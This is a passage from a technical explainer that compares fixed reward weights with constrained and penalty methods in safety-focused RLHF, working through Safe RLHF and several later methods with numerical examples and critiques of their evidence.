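With a floor of 6, A scores 2, B scores 5 and C scores 10 − 4κ, so B scores highest whenever κ is above 1.25. Unlike linear reward weighting, this penalty gives A no credit for exceeding the floor. In the sine and cosine problem with ε = 0.6, the corresponding penalty works for any κ above 2.

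Researchers call such a penalty *exact*, because a finite coefficient gives exactly the constrained solution. Milosevic and colleagues use one for robot control and prove that, in the convex case, the coefficient only has to be as large as the multiplier. (At equality there can be ties. With mixtures of A and C, every mixture that follows C at least half the time ties at κ = 1, so the developer should go slightly higher.)

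A dent in the frontier raises the penalty coefficient κ needed to enforce the safety floor. The best multiplier for the three assistants is 1, but at κ = 1.1, C still scores higher than B, with 5.6 points against 5. The threshold for κ is the most helpfulness a policy can gain for each point by which it misses the floor. Here it is 1.25, because moving from B to C gains 5 points of helpfulness for a 4-point violation. If this rate has no upper limit, no finite coefficient is enough. *A Unifying Theory of Exactness of Linear Penalty Functions* (2018) develops the general condition, known as *calmness*.

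Squaring the violation makes the penalty smoother but no longer exact. If the developer can mix A and C and subtracts (κ/2) times the squared violation, the best mixture misses the floor by 1/κ, however large κ is. The augmented Lagrangian avoids this because its multiplier offsets the gain from violating the floor, so the penalty doesn't have to.

For a language model, the developer has to apply the maximum to the *average* harmlessness. If the developer instead penalised each response that scores below 6, the even mixture would incur a penalty for all of C's responses, even though the mixture's average meets the floor. The penalty would also become an ordinary average over responses, so the method would again be linear reward weighting, with a different safety score.

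Ramirez and colleagues aim their criticism of fixed penalties at weighted sums and exclude penalties on the violation. In practice, a developer who penalizes the violation has to guess how large the coefficient should be. Belouadah and colleagues report that a poor choice leaves either persistent violations or an overly cautious policy.

### Is a floor easier to tune?

Even when a suitable weight exists, the developer has to find it. Ramirez and colleagues compared searching for a penalty with searching for a multiplier step size on a small classification task. The 400 data points were split evenly between two classes, and the classifier had to give class 0 an average probability of at least 70%. This requirement conflicts with accuracy, since a perfect classifier would give class 0 an average probability of about 50%.

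One experiment tried the same 20 values, from 0 to 100, as fixed penalties and as step sizes for updating the multiplier. Fifteen of the step sizes hit the target average probability of 70%, with 84% accuracy. The five smallest failed because the multiplier grew too slowly. None of the 20 penalties hit the target. A penalty of 1 gave an average probability of 54%, and the next value, 2.15, gave 75% with only 74% accuracy.

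This is evidence about tuning, not about which solutions a weight can reach. The multiplier in the successful runs ended at about 1.83, between those two penalties, and the researchers acknowledge that a finer search might well find a penalty that works. A developer would also narrow the range step by step rather than try values across six orders of magnitude.

Their second experiment searches that way. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with at most 50% of its weights active. The first two penalties left 84.5% and 25.3% of the weights active, and repeatedly halving the range between them on a logarithmic scale then gave 68.1%, 54.2%, 39.0%, 46.9% and 50.5%. They stopped after these seven training runs because they accepted anything within one percentage point of the target. Accuracy on the training data was above 99.9% in every run, so missing the target made almost no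 difference to it in this case. But each run took about eight minutes, and a constrained run took only 1.6% longer. If one constrained run is enough, as they report from earlier work, the search takes nearly seven times as long, which would matter a great deal for a large language model.

The other argument for floors doesn't depend on tuning or on the shape of the front. A floor is a public standard that the finished model either meets or fails, so lowering it is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty also relaxes the requirement, but it can look like routine tuning. For average safety scores, where weights and floors trace the same front, this seems the better reason to prefer floors.

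Ramirez and colleagues also present the arguments against their position. They recommend a penalty for goals that are preferences with no natural threshold. Fixed penalties are simple, fit existing training software and often give acceptable results. Constrained training can oscillate, especially when the developer estimates the constraint from small batches of data, and the damping that prevents this has its own settings to tune. They answer that these are reasons to improve constrained methods, because a developer who uses a fixed penalty still faces the same noisy, nonconvex problem and must also search for a coefficient.

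Advocates of constraints have their weakest answer to the objection that a model may satisfy a constraint on its training data and break it in use. They reply that penalties generalise no better. That is a fair comparison, but the developer still lacks the assurance that a floor appears to offer. The developer can at least tell from the multiplier, λ, when a floor is out of reach. If the developer of the three assistants required a harmlessness score of 11, even A would miss it by a point, and λ would keep rising for as long as training continued.

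## Constrained RLHF compared with fixed weights

When both scores are averages and the policy is flexible enough, setting a minimum safety score leads to the same policies as choosing the right fixed weight. Constrained training could still help developers if it found that weight in fewer runs, or if letting the weight change made training work better. Researchers usually report that their constrained method beat some alternative, but that result depends heavily on how carefully they tuned the alternative.

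### How Safe RLHF moves the weight

Most of this work builds on Safe RLHF, a method developed by Dai and colleagues. They started from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, partly because it gave both harmless and harmful responses. Crowdworkers checked each response against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech and financial crime, and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them.

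The reward model learned from the workers' helpfulness rankings, and the cost model from their harmlessness rankings and safety labels together. For a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful response, its loss is

−log σ(C(y₁) − C(y₂)) − log σ(l₁C(y₁)) − log σ(l₂C(y₂))

Here C is the cost, σ is the logistic function, and the label l is 1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. The first term gives the more harmful response a higher cost. The other two terms push the costs of harmful responses above zero and the costs of safe ones below zero.

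Dai and colleagues first state the safety requirement as a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. Reinforcement learning cannot easily enforce that, so they replace it with a limit τ on the average cost. This is a much weaker requirement. With a limit of zero, one response with a cost of 6 is acceptable if two others have a cost of −3 each.

During training, they keep a moving average of recent costs and update the multiplier by

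ln λ ← ln λ + αλ(average cost − τ)

If α = 0.04 and the average cost is 2 points above the limit, λ rises from 1 to about 1.08. Updating the logarithm of λ keeps λ positive, so the training objective always penalizes harm, even when the policy is well within the limit.

They also divide the combined objective by 1 + λ and split the KL penalty equally between the reward and the cost. The policy therefore maximises the average of

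(R − λC) / (1 + λ)

minus a KL penalty with a constant coefficient of β/2, which was 0.05 in their experiments. As in the previous section, this is linear reward weighting with a weight, w = 1/(1 + λ), that moves during training.

*BeaverTails* (2023), which introduced the dataset of that name, used an earlier version of this approach. In its experiments, training Alpaca-7B with an adaptive multiplier lowered the costs of the model's responses to prompts designed to provoke harm. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same multiplier update to models that take images as well as text.

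### What three rounds of training achieved

Dai and colleagues trained their model in three rounds. In each round they collected new responses and labels, trained new reward and cost models, and then trained the policy. From the second round on, researchers also attacked the current model and added the successful prompts to the data.

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
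| Starting multiplier | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier step size α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weight on imitating sample answers | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Cost model's accuracy in telling safe from harmful | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

On the evaluation prompts, crowdworkers judged 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the final model gained 363.86 Elo points over Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 237.98 for harmlessness, which correspond to win rates of about 89% and 80%. With GPT-4 as the judge, the gains were 244.91 and 268.31 points, which correspond to win rates of about 80% and 82%.

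Both measures improved greatly, but the baseline model had little safety training, and the gains come from the whole process. New prompts, new labels and a smaller weight on imitation could all have contributed. The gains would be at least as large if a well-chosen fixed weight had replaced the multiplier.

The results also don't show whether the final model met its limit of −3. Dai and colleagues report that most of its responses scored below zero on a cost model trained with data from all three rounds, but the limit applied to the average score from a different cost model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee that a trained model satisfies its constraint.

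### The seven fixed weights

To test the moving multiplier itself, Dai and colleagues trained policies on R − νC with ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. GPT-4 then compared each policy's responses with Alpaca-7B's. The researchers plotted the win rates without listing them, and drew two conclusions:

- At 0.01 and 0.5, and at 5, 10 and 100, training over-optimised one goal at the expense of the other.
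- At 1 and 2, the policies still improved less than Safe RLHF's did.

The seven values cover a wide range, but only two fall in the part that matters. They correspond to weights on helpfulness of 0.5 and 0.33. A developer who saw these results would next try a value of 1.5, which gives a helpfulness weight between these two. Safe RLHF also had settings to choose, including the cost limit, the starting multiplier and the step size, all of which changed between rounds.

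Suppose the multiplier settled at 1.5. A run with ν fixed at 1.5 and the same KL penalty would have the same ideal policy, which the penalty makes unique. The most informative comparison would therefore be to train again from the start with ν fixed at 1.5. If the results matched, the multiplier would have saved the developer from searching for the right weight. If the fixed-weight run did worse, the changing weight must have helped training reach the ideal policy.

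A dent in the front probably doesn't explain Safe RLHF's advantage. Its multiplier update has no damping term, and an undamped multiplier alternates between A and C without settling on B. If Safe RLHF beat the runs at ν = 1 and ν = 2 on both average scores, those runs had failed to find the best policies for their own weights. But the plot shows win rates rather than average scores, so even that conclusion is uncertain.

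Dai and colleagues also trained a model with the conventional method, using a single overall preference. It became notably more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less than with Safe RLHF. This result supports collecting separate judgements of helpfulness and harm, which a developer can also do with fixed weights.

### Replacing the multiplier with a fixed penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, drop the multiplier and penalise only the amount by which average cost exceeds the limit:

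average reward − κ max(0, average cost − τ)

This is an exact penalty of the kind described in the previous section. Training optimizes R − κC while the policy is over the limit and R alone once it is within the limit. Each step therefore uses one of two fixed weights on helpfulness, 1/(1 + κ) or 1, and a policy that hovers around the limit is trained on a mix of the two. If the right multiplier is 1 and κ is 10, about one step in ten would include the penalty.

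Pandit and colleagues prove that the best policy for this objective is at least as helpful as the best policy within the limit, and exceeds the limit by at most ε if κ ≥ R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest absolute value a reward can take. This bound on κ seems to be too small by a factor of two when rewards can be negative. Breaking the limit can then gain up to 2R_max in reward, so κ must be at least 2R_max/ε to rule out violations larger than ε. With either bound, the theorem applies to the best policy, not to the one that training produces. In practice, the researchers chose κ by trying several values.

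They criticise Safe RLHF for meeting its constraint only on average across training. They argue that resisting *jailbreaks* (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) requires guarantees for individual responses. But they acknowledge that their own constraint also limits only the average cost. A policy can satisfy it and still give some very harmful answers.

Their experiments also changed the cost model. They trained a version of Llama 2 on 2,500 prompts and responses labelled safe or unsafe, without rankings, and otherwise kept Safe RLHF's training set-up. Human judges compared the result with Safe RLHF on 1,172 test prompts that included jailbreaks.

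| Measure | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 602 | 503 | 67 | 54% |
| Harmlessness | 677 | 455 | 40 | 59% |

The gains are modest, and the new cost model might account for all of them. Pandit and colleagues present good evidence that it is better than Safe RLHF's cost model. When an author asked how a character could realistically pick a lock and the response recommended calling a locksmith, Safe RLHF's model marked the response as unsafe, apparently because of the topic. On XSTest, the benchmark for exaggerated refusal, the new model's verdicts scored 0.91 and 0.96 on two sets of responses, close to the human scores of 0.89 and 0.92. The old model's scored 0.07 and 0.32.

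Their explanation for the old model's errors is less convincing. They argue that k responses produce k(k − 1)/2 rankings but only k safety labels, so the rankings outweigh the labels. But the loss that Dai and colleagues published includes both responses' labels for every ranked pair, so it has two label terms for each ranking term, whatever the value of k.

Pandit and colleagues also report that Safe RLHF's cost model marked only 94 of 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF policy as safe. This is hard to reconcile with the original paper, in which Dai and colleagues trained the policy to score well on such a model and found that most of its responses did. Harder prompts and a different way of converting costs into safe or unsafe labels might each explain part of the difference.

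On 120 jailbreak prompts, the new policy gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF gave 22. But safety was scored with the new cost model, which had also been used to train the new policy. To find out whether the penalty itself helps, researchers would have to use one cost model throughout and compare the penalty with both a moving multiplier and a carefully tuned fixed weight.

### Switching between scores

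A developer can also use the safety score for some responses and the helpfulness score for the rest. Meta did this for Llama 2 in 2023, training a separate reward model for each score. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was of a kind likely to draw out unsafe answers, or if the safety score was below 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Otherwise, the reward was the helpfulness score. This rule never adds the two scores, though Dai and colleagues describe Llama 2's method as similar to manual weighting.

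Suppose A, B and C are three possible responses to one prompt. Each response's reward is its harmlessness score if that score is below 6, and its helpfulness score otherwise.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Switched reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 10 | 2 |
| B | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 10 | 2 | 2 |

B now has the highest reward, although no fixed weight selects it. Choosing evenly between A and C still has a reward of only 2, even though on average it is more helpful than B and just as harmless. The switch reaches a different policy by changing what counts as a good result. It suits a developer who wants every response to be acceptably safe, but not one who cares about average helpfulness and average harmlessness.

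A response that falls below the harmlessness threshold can still beat one that meets it, because the two scores share a scale. A response with a helpfulness of 9 and a harmlessness of 5.9 would receive a reward of 5.9 and beat B. Meta's low threshold reduces this problem, since a response that triggers the rule on an ordinary prompt receives less than 0.15 before any rescaling, and most helpful responses would receive more.

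Pandit and colleagues' more recent penalty is similar to this rule, but it switches according to the policy's average cost, so it can accept the even mixture of A and C. Llama 2's rule rejects that mixture because it evaluates each response separately.

### Keeping the last policy steady

As the previous section showed, a moving multiplier can circle around the right answer instead of settling there. For a simple case, suppose one player chooses x to make the product xy as large as possible, while another chooses y to make it as small as possible. The solution is (0, 0). If both players take small steps of size a, the updates are

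x ← x + ay and y ← y − ax

Squaring and adding the new values shows that each step multiplies the squared distance from (0, 0) by 1 + a². The players therefore spiral outwards, but their average position can still be close to the solution.

Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, address the problem by having each update anticipate the next one. When they train language models, they replace the current violation v_t in the multiplier update with

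2v_t − v_{t−1} = v_t + (v_t − v_{t−1})

This has the same form as the PI controller from the previous section applied to the logarithm of the multiplier, with equal weight on the violation and on its latest change.

The final policy provably approaches the best constrained policy at a geometric rate if the method can adjust response probabilities directly. For a neural network, it approaches a region around the best policy, and the size of that region depends on errors in the updates. The proof assumes a different policy update from the one used in the language-model experiment.

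In their small example, a policy chooses between two responses, with rewards of 1 and 0, and is allowed to give the rewarded one at most 30% of the time. The reference policy gives it exactly 30% of the time, so the best policy is the reference policy itself. With a KL coefficient of 0.05 and step sizes of 0.6, the ordinary multiplier method kept oscillating, while the optimistic one converged to that policy.

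A fixed weight of λ = 1 can reach the same policy here. The gain in reward then exactly cancels the penalty, so the KL term keeps the policy giving the rewarded response 30% of the time. At λ = 0.9 that share would rise to about 76%, and at λ = 1.1 it would fall to about 5%. The multiplier method's advantage is that it finds the weight, which a developer would otherwise have to guess quite precisely.

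For the language-model test, Li and colleagues used Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF's first round. They set the limit on average cost at zero and used the PKU-SafeRLHF-30K data, with about 27,000 training prompts and 3,000 test prompts. They report that the optimistic method met the limit with competitive rewards, while the ordinary method was less safe at the end of training. On the test prompts, the optimistic method also scored higher on average for both helpfulness and safety. They show these results in plots without exact figures, and the scores come from the same kind of learned models that guided training.

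The researchers also made the baseline unstable on purpose. They set the multiplier's step size to 0.5, at least 12 times as large as Dai and colleagues' values, and the policy's learning rate to about five times theirs. They say they did this to test how robust their optimistic method was. That is a reasonable test, and a method that tolerates poor settings saves tuning. But it does not show whether the optimistic method would beat ordinary Safe RLHF at sensible step sizes, or whether it would beat a fixed weight, which cannot oscillate in this way.

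### Solving for the multiplier first

With a KL penalty, a developer can find the multiplier before training the policy. This is the idea behind *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, which Huang, Li and colleagues published in 2024. For any λ, the ideal policy multiplies each reference probability by exp((r − λc)/β) and rescales the results, as in the earlier discussion of ties. Putting this policy into the Lagrangian leaves a function of λ alone:

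g(λ) = β E_x[ log E_y[ exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y))/β) ] ] + λτ

The inner average is over the reference model's responses, so the developer can estimate it by sampling and scoring them. The slope of g is τ minus the average cost of the ideal policy for that λ. Since g is convex, the slope never falls as λ rises, so the developer can find where it is zero by repeatedly halving a range of λ values. At that λ, the ideal policy's average cost is exactly τ. If the slope is positive at λ = 0, the ideal policy stays under the limit without a safety penalty.

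To see this with a safety floor, take a single prompt to which the reference model gives C's response with probability 0.8 and A's response otherwise. The floor is 6 and β is 1. The ideal policy meets the floor when both responses have a probability of 1/2, so

0.8 exp(10 + 2λ) = 0.2 exp(2 + 10λ)

and λ = 1 + (log 4)/8, or about 1.17. The developer then trains once to maximise H + 1.17S minus the KL penalty. Dividing by 2.17 turns this into ordinary linear reward weighting with w ≈ 0.46 and a KL coefficient of about 0.46. The constraint has become a fixed weight, and the policy that it selects is one that a lucky guess would also have found.

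The weakness, as Li and colleagues point out, is that a real network may not be able to reach the ideal policy. If training falls short and leaves the average cost above the limit, the weight stays the same, whereas Safe RLHF's multiplier would keep rising. A developer could measure the finished model's cost, correct the weight and train again, but would then lose some of the advantage of training only once.

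### A helpfulness floor on stored responses

In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) used the same dual function in an experiment where the ideal policy is easy to compute. They took about 74,000 training comparisons and 7,000 test comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF. They did not train a language model. For each prompt, the policy only divided its probability between the two responses in the dataset. Alpaca-7B's probabilities for those responses supplied the reference policy, and simple linear models supplied the scores.

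They also reversed the usual roles, maximising safety while requiring a minimum average helpfulness. They set this minimum 70% of the way from the reference policy's average to the highest average achievable by choosing between the two responses.

| Average score | Reference, training data | New policy, training data | New policy, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (floor: −0.6473) | −0.8867 | −0.6479 | −0.6287 |
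| Safety | −1.8997 | −1.6034 | −1.6044 |

The new policy missed the floor by 0.0006 on the training data and met it on the test data. It was also safer than the reference policy, so the reference was not on the front of average scores. Latham and Moharrami stress that these scores come from their fitted models, and that meeting the floor does not establish that people would find the responses helpful enough.

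The paper does not compare this policy with fixed weights, but the comparison would add little. The final policy is optimal for a single weight, the average of the multipliers over 1,000 updates, so a developer who fixed the weight at that average would get exactly the same policy. The method's contribution is to find this weight automatically.

Latham and Moharrami also set the floor in a useful way, as a required improvement over the reference policy. A score learned from rankings has no natural zero, so an absolute floor on it has no fixed meaning. A required improvement has a fixed meaning because any constant added to a prompt's scores cancels when the two policies are compared. Latham and Moharrami note this advantage in their theory, and their 70% rule benefits from it in the experiment.

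### Choosing among responses at run time

LARA, the method in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026), leaves the language model unchanged. It solves for λ as above, using 2,000 prompts with 20 sampled responses each. It then answers a new prompt by *best-of-N* sampling, drawing N responses and returning the one with the highest r − λc. If the safety requirement changes, the developer only has to solve for a new λ.

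The LARA experiments used Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, both first fine-tuned to follow instructions, with reward and cost models trained on BeaverTails. The limit on average cost was −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen, because the Llama model already had a low average cost and the Qwen model did not. The limits are therefore not a common safety standard. The cost models were trained only on rankings, so a cost of zero does not mark the boundary between safe and harmful here.

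They also varied the limit for the Llama model, with N = 20:

| Limit on average cost | Multiplier λ | Measured average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | none | cannot meet the limit |

The method met every achievable limit, which is more direct evidence of constraint satisfaction than the Safe RLHF experiments provide. The multipliers also measure how much helpfulness is lost for a further gain in safety. Tightening the limit from −4.25 to −4.50 reduced the weight on helpfulness from about 0.38 to 0.05. A developer who saw λ jump like that would know that the model could produce almost no safer responses.

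Chittepu and colleagues conclude that any multiplier λ smaller than theirs would break the limit, but their figures show that their choice is slightly too conservative. At a limit of −3.50 they chose λ = 0.066, but λ = 0 already met the limit with an average cost of −3.503. At a limit of −4.00 they chose λ = 0.605, but the measured costs suggest that about 0.4 would have been enough. This is probably because the formula for λ assumes the ideal policy, whereas best-of-N always returns the top-scoring response and so behaves somewhat differently.

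A fixed weight is unusually easy to tune here. Once the developer has sampled and scored 20 responses to each prompt, trying another λ only requires picking the best response to each prompt again. The developer could search a hundred values directly, without any training, and measure the cost of the actual system at each one. This search should find a λ at least as good as LARA's, provided the developer checks it on fresh prompts.

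The researchers also prove a bound on the error in λ, but it is too loose to be useful in practice. One term grows exponentially as β shrinks. With scores between −1 and 1, β = 1 and multipliers of up to 2, that term exceeds 18,000 for 20 responses per prompt, even though costs cannot differ by more than 2. The measurements in the table are much better evidence that 20 responses are enough for moderate limits.

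In the main comparison, other learned reward and cost models scored the responses to 1,024 BeaverTails prompts. Safe RLHF had the best trade-off overall, and LARA with λ ≈ 0.6 had the best among the methods that leave the model unchanged. LARA was more helpful than SafeDPO, a variant of DPO with a safety constraint, and about as harmless. The fixed-weight alternatives were λ = 0, which ignores safety, and λ = 2, which the researchers deliberately set too high. LARA also uses a fixed weight, so the comparison shows that 0.6 is a better weight than 0 or 2, but not that LARA has an advantage over fixed weights in general.

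When GPT-4o-mini rated the same methods from 1 to 10, changing λ made little difference to the ratings of the best-of-N responses. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge, because its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the learned models. GPT-4o-mini may well have given good answers high marks on both measures. But λ may instead have mostly changed the learned cost, with little effect on how safe the answers were. Distinguishing between these explanations would require human ratings of the same responses.

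## What a minimum safety level guarantees

LARA kept average cost within every limit its model could meet, but an average reveals little about any one response. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 responses, of which 990 have a cost of −1 and 10 have a cost of 50. The average is

(990 × (−1) + 10 × 50) / 1,000 = −0.49

This passes a limit of 0, although one response in a hundred is very harmful. The safe responses offset the harmful ones, even if they prevent no harm. If each safe response had a cost of −2 instead of −1, perhaps because the model had learned to refuse more emphatically, the limit would allow up to about 3.8% harmful responses instead of 2.0%.

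Peng, Guo and colleagues call this *safety compensation* in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024), and found it in trained models. After they trained Llama3.2-3B with Safe RLHF, its average cost was −6.92, well below zero, the threshold between safe and harmful. But 23% of its responses were still unsafe according to the same cost model. In another experiment, they started with a model that met the average limit even though nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Training under that limit made the model no safer, because it already met the limit.

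### Stronger promises and what they cost

To compare stronger promises, suppose 100 of the 1,000 requests are risky. The model can recognise these requests, and one in ten answers to them is harmful, but it can't tell which. A harmful answer has a cost of 50, and any other response, including a refusal, has a cost of −1. If the model answers everything, it gives the ten harmful responses above. The table shows how much it can answer under each promise.

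| Promise | Risky requests answered | All requests answered | Expected harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost of at most 0 | 100% | 100% | 10 |
| At most 0.5% of responses unsafe | 50% | 95% | 5 |
| Average cost of at most 0 on each prompt | 19.6% | 92.0% | 2.0 |
| Average cost of at most 0 over the worst 5% of responses | 9.8% | 91.0% | 1.0 |
| No unsafe response | 0% | 90% | 0 |

A limit on the share of unsafe responses gives no extra credit for making a safe response even safer. But it counts a slightly unsafe response the same as a disastrous one, and it allows all the unsafe responses to be about the same topic.

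A limit for each prompt prevents that concentration, because ordinary requests can no longer offset risky ones. However, responses to the same prompt can still offset each other. In the example, the model can still answer a risky request about a fifth of the time, because its refusals the rest of the time bring the average down.

The limit on the worst 5% restricts what earlier sections called the tail cost, or *conditional value-at-risk*. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) gives the general form of this constraint for reinforcement learning. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version of RLHF that instead maximises the average reward of the worst responses. If the average cost of the worst 5% is at most 0, no more than 5% of responses are unsafe, and the overall average cost is at most 0 too. But the tail limit does not imply the limit for each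 prompt, because a rare prompt could get a harmful answer every time. The order of the tail and per-prompt rows therefore depends on the example.

Ruling out unsafe responses altogether implies all the other guarantees. Here it removes only 10% of the answers, because the model can identify risky requests. If it could not, it would have to refuse all 1,000 requests to rule out unsafe responses, and could answer only about 98 under the tail limit.

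A stricter safety requirement doesn't have to make a trained model less helpful than a looser one. Peng and colleagues' method, RePO, aims for no unsafe responses. It trains on helpfulness alone when a response is safe and subtracts a penalty when it is not. On Llama3.2-3B, 91% of responses were safe with RePO, compared with 77% with Safe RLHF, which has a looser requirement. RePO raised the starting model's helpfulness score by 0.16, while Safe RLHF lowered it by 1.20.

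RePO penalises the average of max(0, cost). With any fixed penalty weight, this is still linear reward weighting. RePO's improvement probably comes from no longer rewarding the model for making safe responses even safer. The usual duality theorem doesn't apply to RePO's constraint, because this average can never be below its limit of zero. Peng and colleagues therefore let the penalty weight rise until it reaches a cap. Pandit and colleagues kept their own constraint on the average because they expected that enforcing a constraint on every response would make training brittle, with the worst violation driving the updates.

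### How many responses to test

Suppose a developer wants to show that fewer than 0.1% of responses are harmful. If the true rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no harmful response in n independent tests would be 0.999ⁿ. For 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%:

n ≥ log 0.05 / log 0.999 ≈ 2,995

If none of n responses is harmful, they bound the rate of harmful responses below about 3/n, so about 3,000 such responses are enough for a bound of 0.1%. If one response is harmful, the developer needs about 4,700 for the same bound. The ten harmful responses in the opening example are consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.7%.

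A model has to be much safer than the limit to pass such a test reliably. If its true rate of harmful responses is 0.05%, half the limit, it has only a 22% chance of producing 2,995 clean responses. At 0.01%, the chance is 74%. A rate just under 0.1% meets the limit but still means almost 1,000 harmful responses per million.

Establishing a limit for each prompt takes far more data. To establish the same rate for each of 1,000 prompts with 95% overall confidence, a developer would need about 9,900 clean responses per prompt, or almost 10 million in total. The result would not cover any other prompt.

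*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) points out that enforcing a tail limit with simple sampling discards every response outside the tail, or 19 in every 20 when the tail is the worst 5%. Its method samples low-reward responses more often, so the model gets more training on rare failures.

No finite test can show that a model never gives an unsafe response. *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes InferenceGuard, a method meant to guarantee safety while the model generates text. It gives each response a safety budget and subtracts costs as the text grows. Costs can't be negative, so safe text never restores the budget. The method samples several continuations, rejects those that exhaust the budget or seem likely to, and continues from the best of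 the rest.

Ji and colleagues prove that the ideal policy for this problem stays within the budget with probability 1, provided that some policy can. But the search they run considers only a limited number of continuations. On test prompts, it kept 91.04% of responses from Alpaca-7B within the budget, and 100% of those from Beaver-7B-v3, which had already had safety training. If the test used all 3,400 prompts in the test set, the 100% result puts the failure rate on similar prompts below about 0.09%. The paper leaves jailbreaks to future work.

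### A safety test that can reject the model

High-confidence safe RLHF (HC-RLHF), the method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, keeps the limit on average cost but adds a statistical test. The developer sets some prompts aside and trains on the others under a deliberately pessimistic constraint:

average cost + K × standard deviation of cost ≤ τ

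The factor K is larger when the batches or the test set are small. After training, the developer scores the model's responses to the reserved prompts and computes an upper confidence bound:

average cost + t × standard deviation / √m

Here m is the number of test responses, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the bound is at most τ, the method returns the model. Otherwise, it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might keep using an earlier model.

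For the 1,000 responses in the opening example, the 95% bound is about −0.23, so the model passes a limit of 0. With only 100 responses, 99 at −1 and one at 50, the average is the same but the bound is 0.36, so the method returns no model. The test guards against too little data, but it still lets safe responses offset harmful ones.

The theorem states that the chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds τ is at most δ, which the developer chooses. It assumes that the sample average follows a normal distribution. This assumption is usually reasonable for large samples but can fail when harms are rare and severe. Suppose 2% of responses cost 50 and the rest cost −1, so the true average is 0.02 and the model should fail. A sample of 100 has a 13% chance of containing no harmful response. In that case every cost is −1, the standard deviation is zero and the model passes, so the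 error rate is well above the intended 5%.

The paper offers Hoeffding's inequality as a safer alternative to the t-test, because it requires only that costs have known limits. But it needs many more responses. When costs can range from −1 to 50, showing that an average of −0.49 is below 0 takes about 16,200 responses, compared with about 290 for the t-test.

In one experiment, the researchers set τ = 0 and δ = 0.1 and trained 30 Qwen2-1.5B models, each on a sample of 1,000 prompts. None of the models exceeded the limit on a large separate dataset. With no failures in 30 runs, the failure rate is below about 9.5% with 95% confidence, just enough to support the promised 10%. But every model also passed the safety test, so the experiment didn't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

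A second experiment reserved 4,000 prompts for the test and tried five limits on Llama3.2-3B, with one run each. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. Some of this advantage may come from training towards a stricter target, which a developer could also do with Safe RLHF. The pessimism did not obviously make responses less helpful. On 100 prompts, GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's response more helpful than Safe RLHF's 55% of the time and less helpful 30%.

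The guarantee also weakens if a developer keeps testing models until one passes. If each of ten unsafe models has a 10% chance of passing on fresh test data, the chance that at least one passes is about 65%. Reusing the same test prompts weakens the guarantee further, because the developer may start choosing settings that happen to do well on those prompts.

### Comparing whole distributions

In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu and colleagues present Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), a method that compares all of a policy's costs with those of a reference policy. It relies on *first-order stochastic dominance*, which here means that the new policy's cost is no higher than the reference's at any percentile. Equivalently, the new policy is no more likely than the reference to exceed any given level of harm. A policy with this property has a tail cost no higher than the reference's,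 whether the tail is the worst 5% or the worst 0.1%.

Full dominance is hard to train for, so RAD uses a substitute. It sorts both policies' costs, measures how much lower the new policy's cost is at each percentile, and requires the average of these improvements to be at least κ. Percentiles where the new policy has the higher cost count as zero.

| | Reference | P | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | −2 | −3 | −12 |
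| Middle cost | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Highest cost | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Average improvement counted by RAD | | 2.7 | 4.0 |

P is safer than the reference at every percentile. Q's worst response is more harmful than the reference's, but its mildest response is so much milder that Q gets the higher score. With κ = 3, only Q meets the constraint. So the substitute can bring back the offsetting that RAD is meant to prevent.

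Chittepu and colleagues allow for this in their theory. They prove that the constraint lowers risk by at least κ only if the new policy is not worse at any percentile, and they report that violations of this condition usually approach zero as training converges. A developer would have to check the condition for the finished model, and the extreme percentiles are the hardest to estimate. The developer can also give some percentiles more weight. Weighting only the worst 10% constrains the tail cost, which would favour P in the example.

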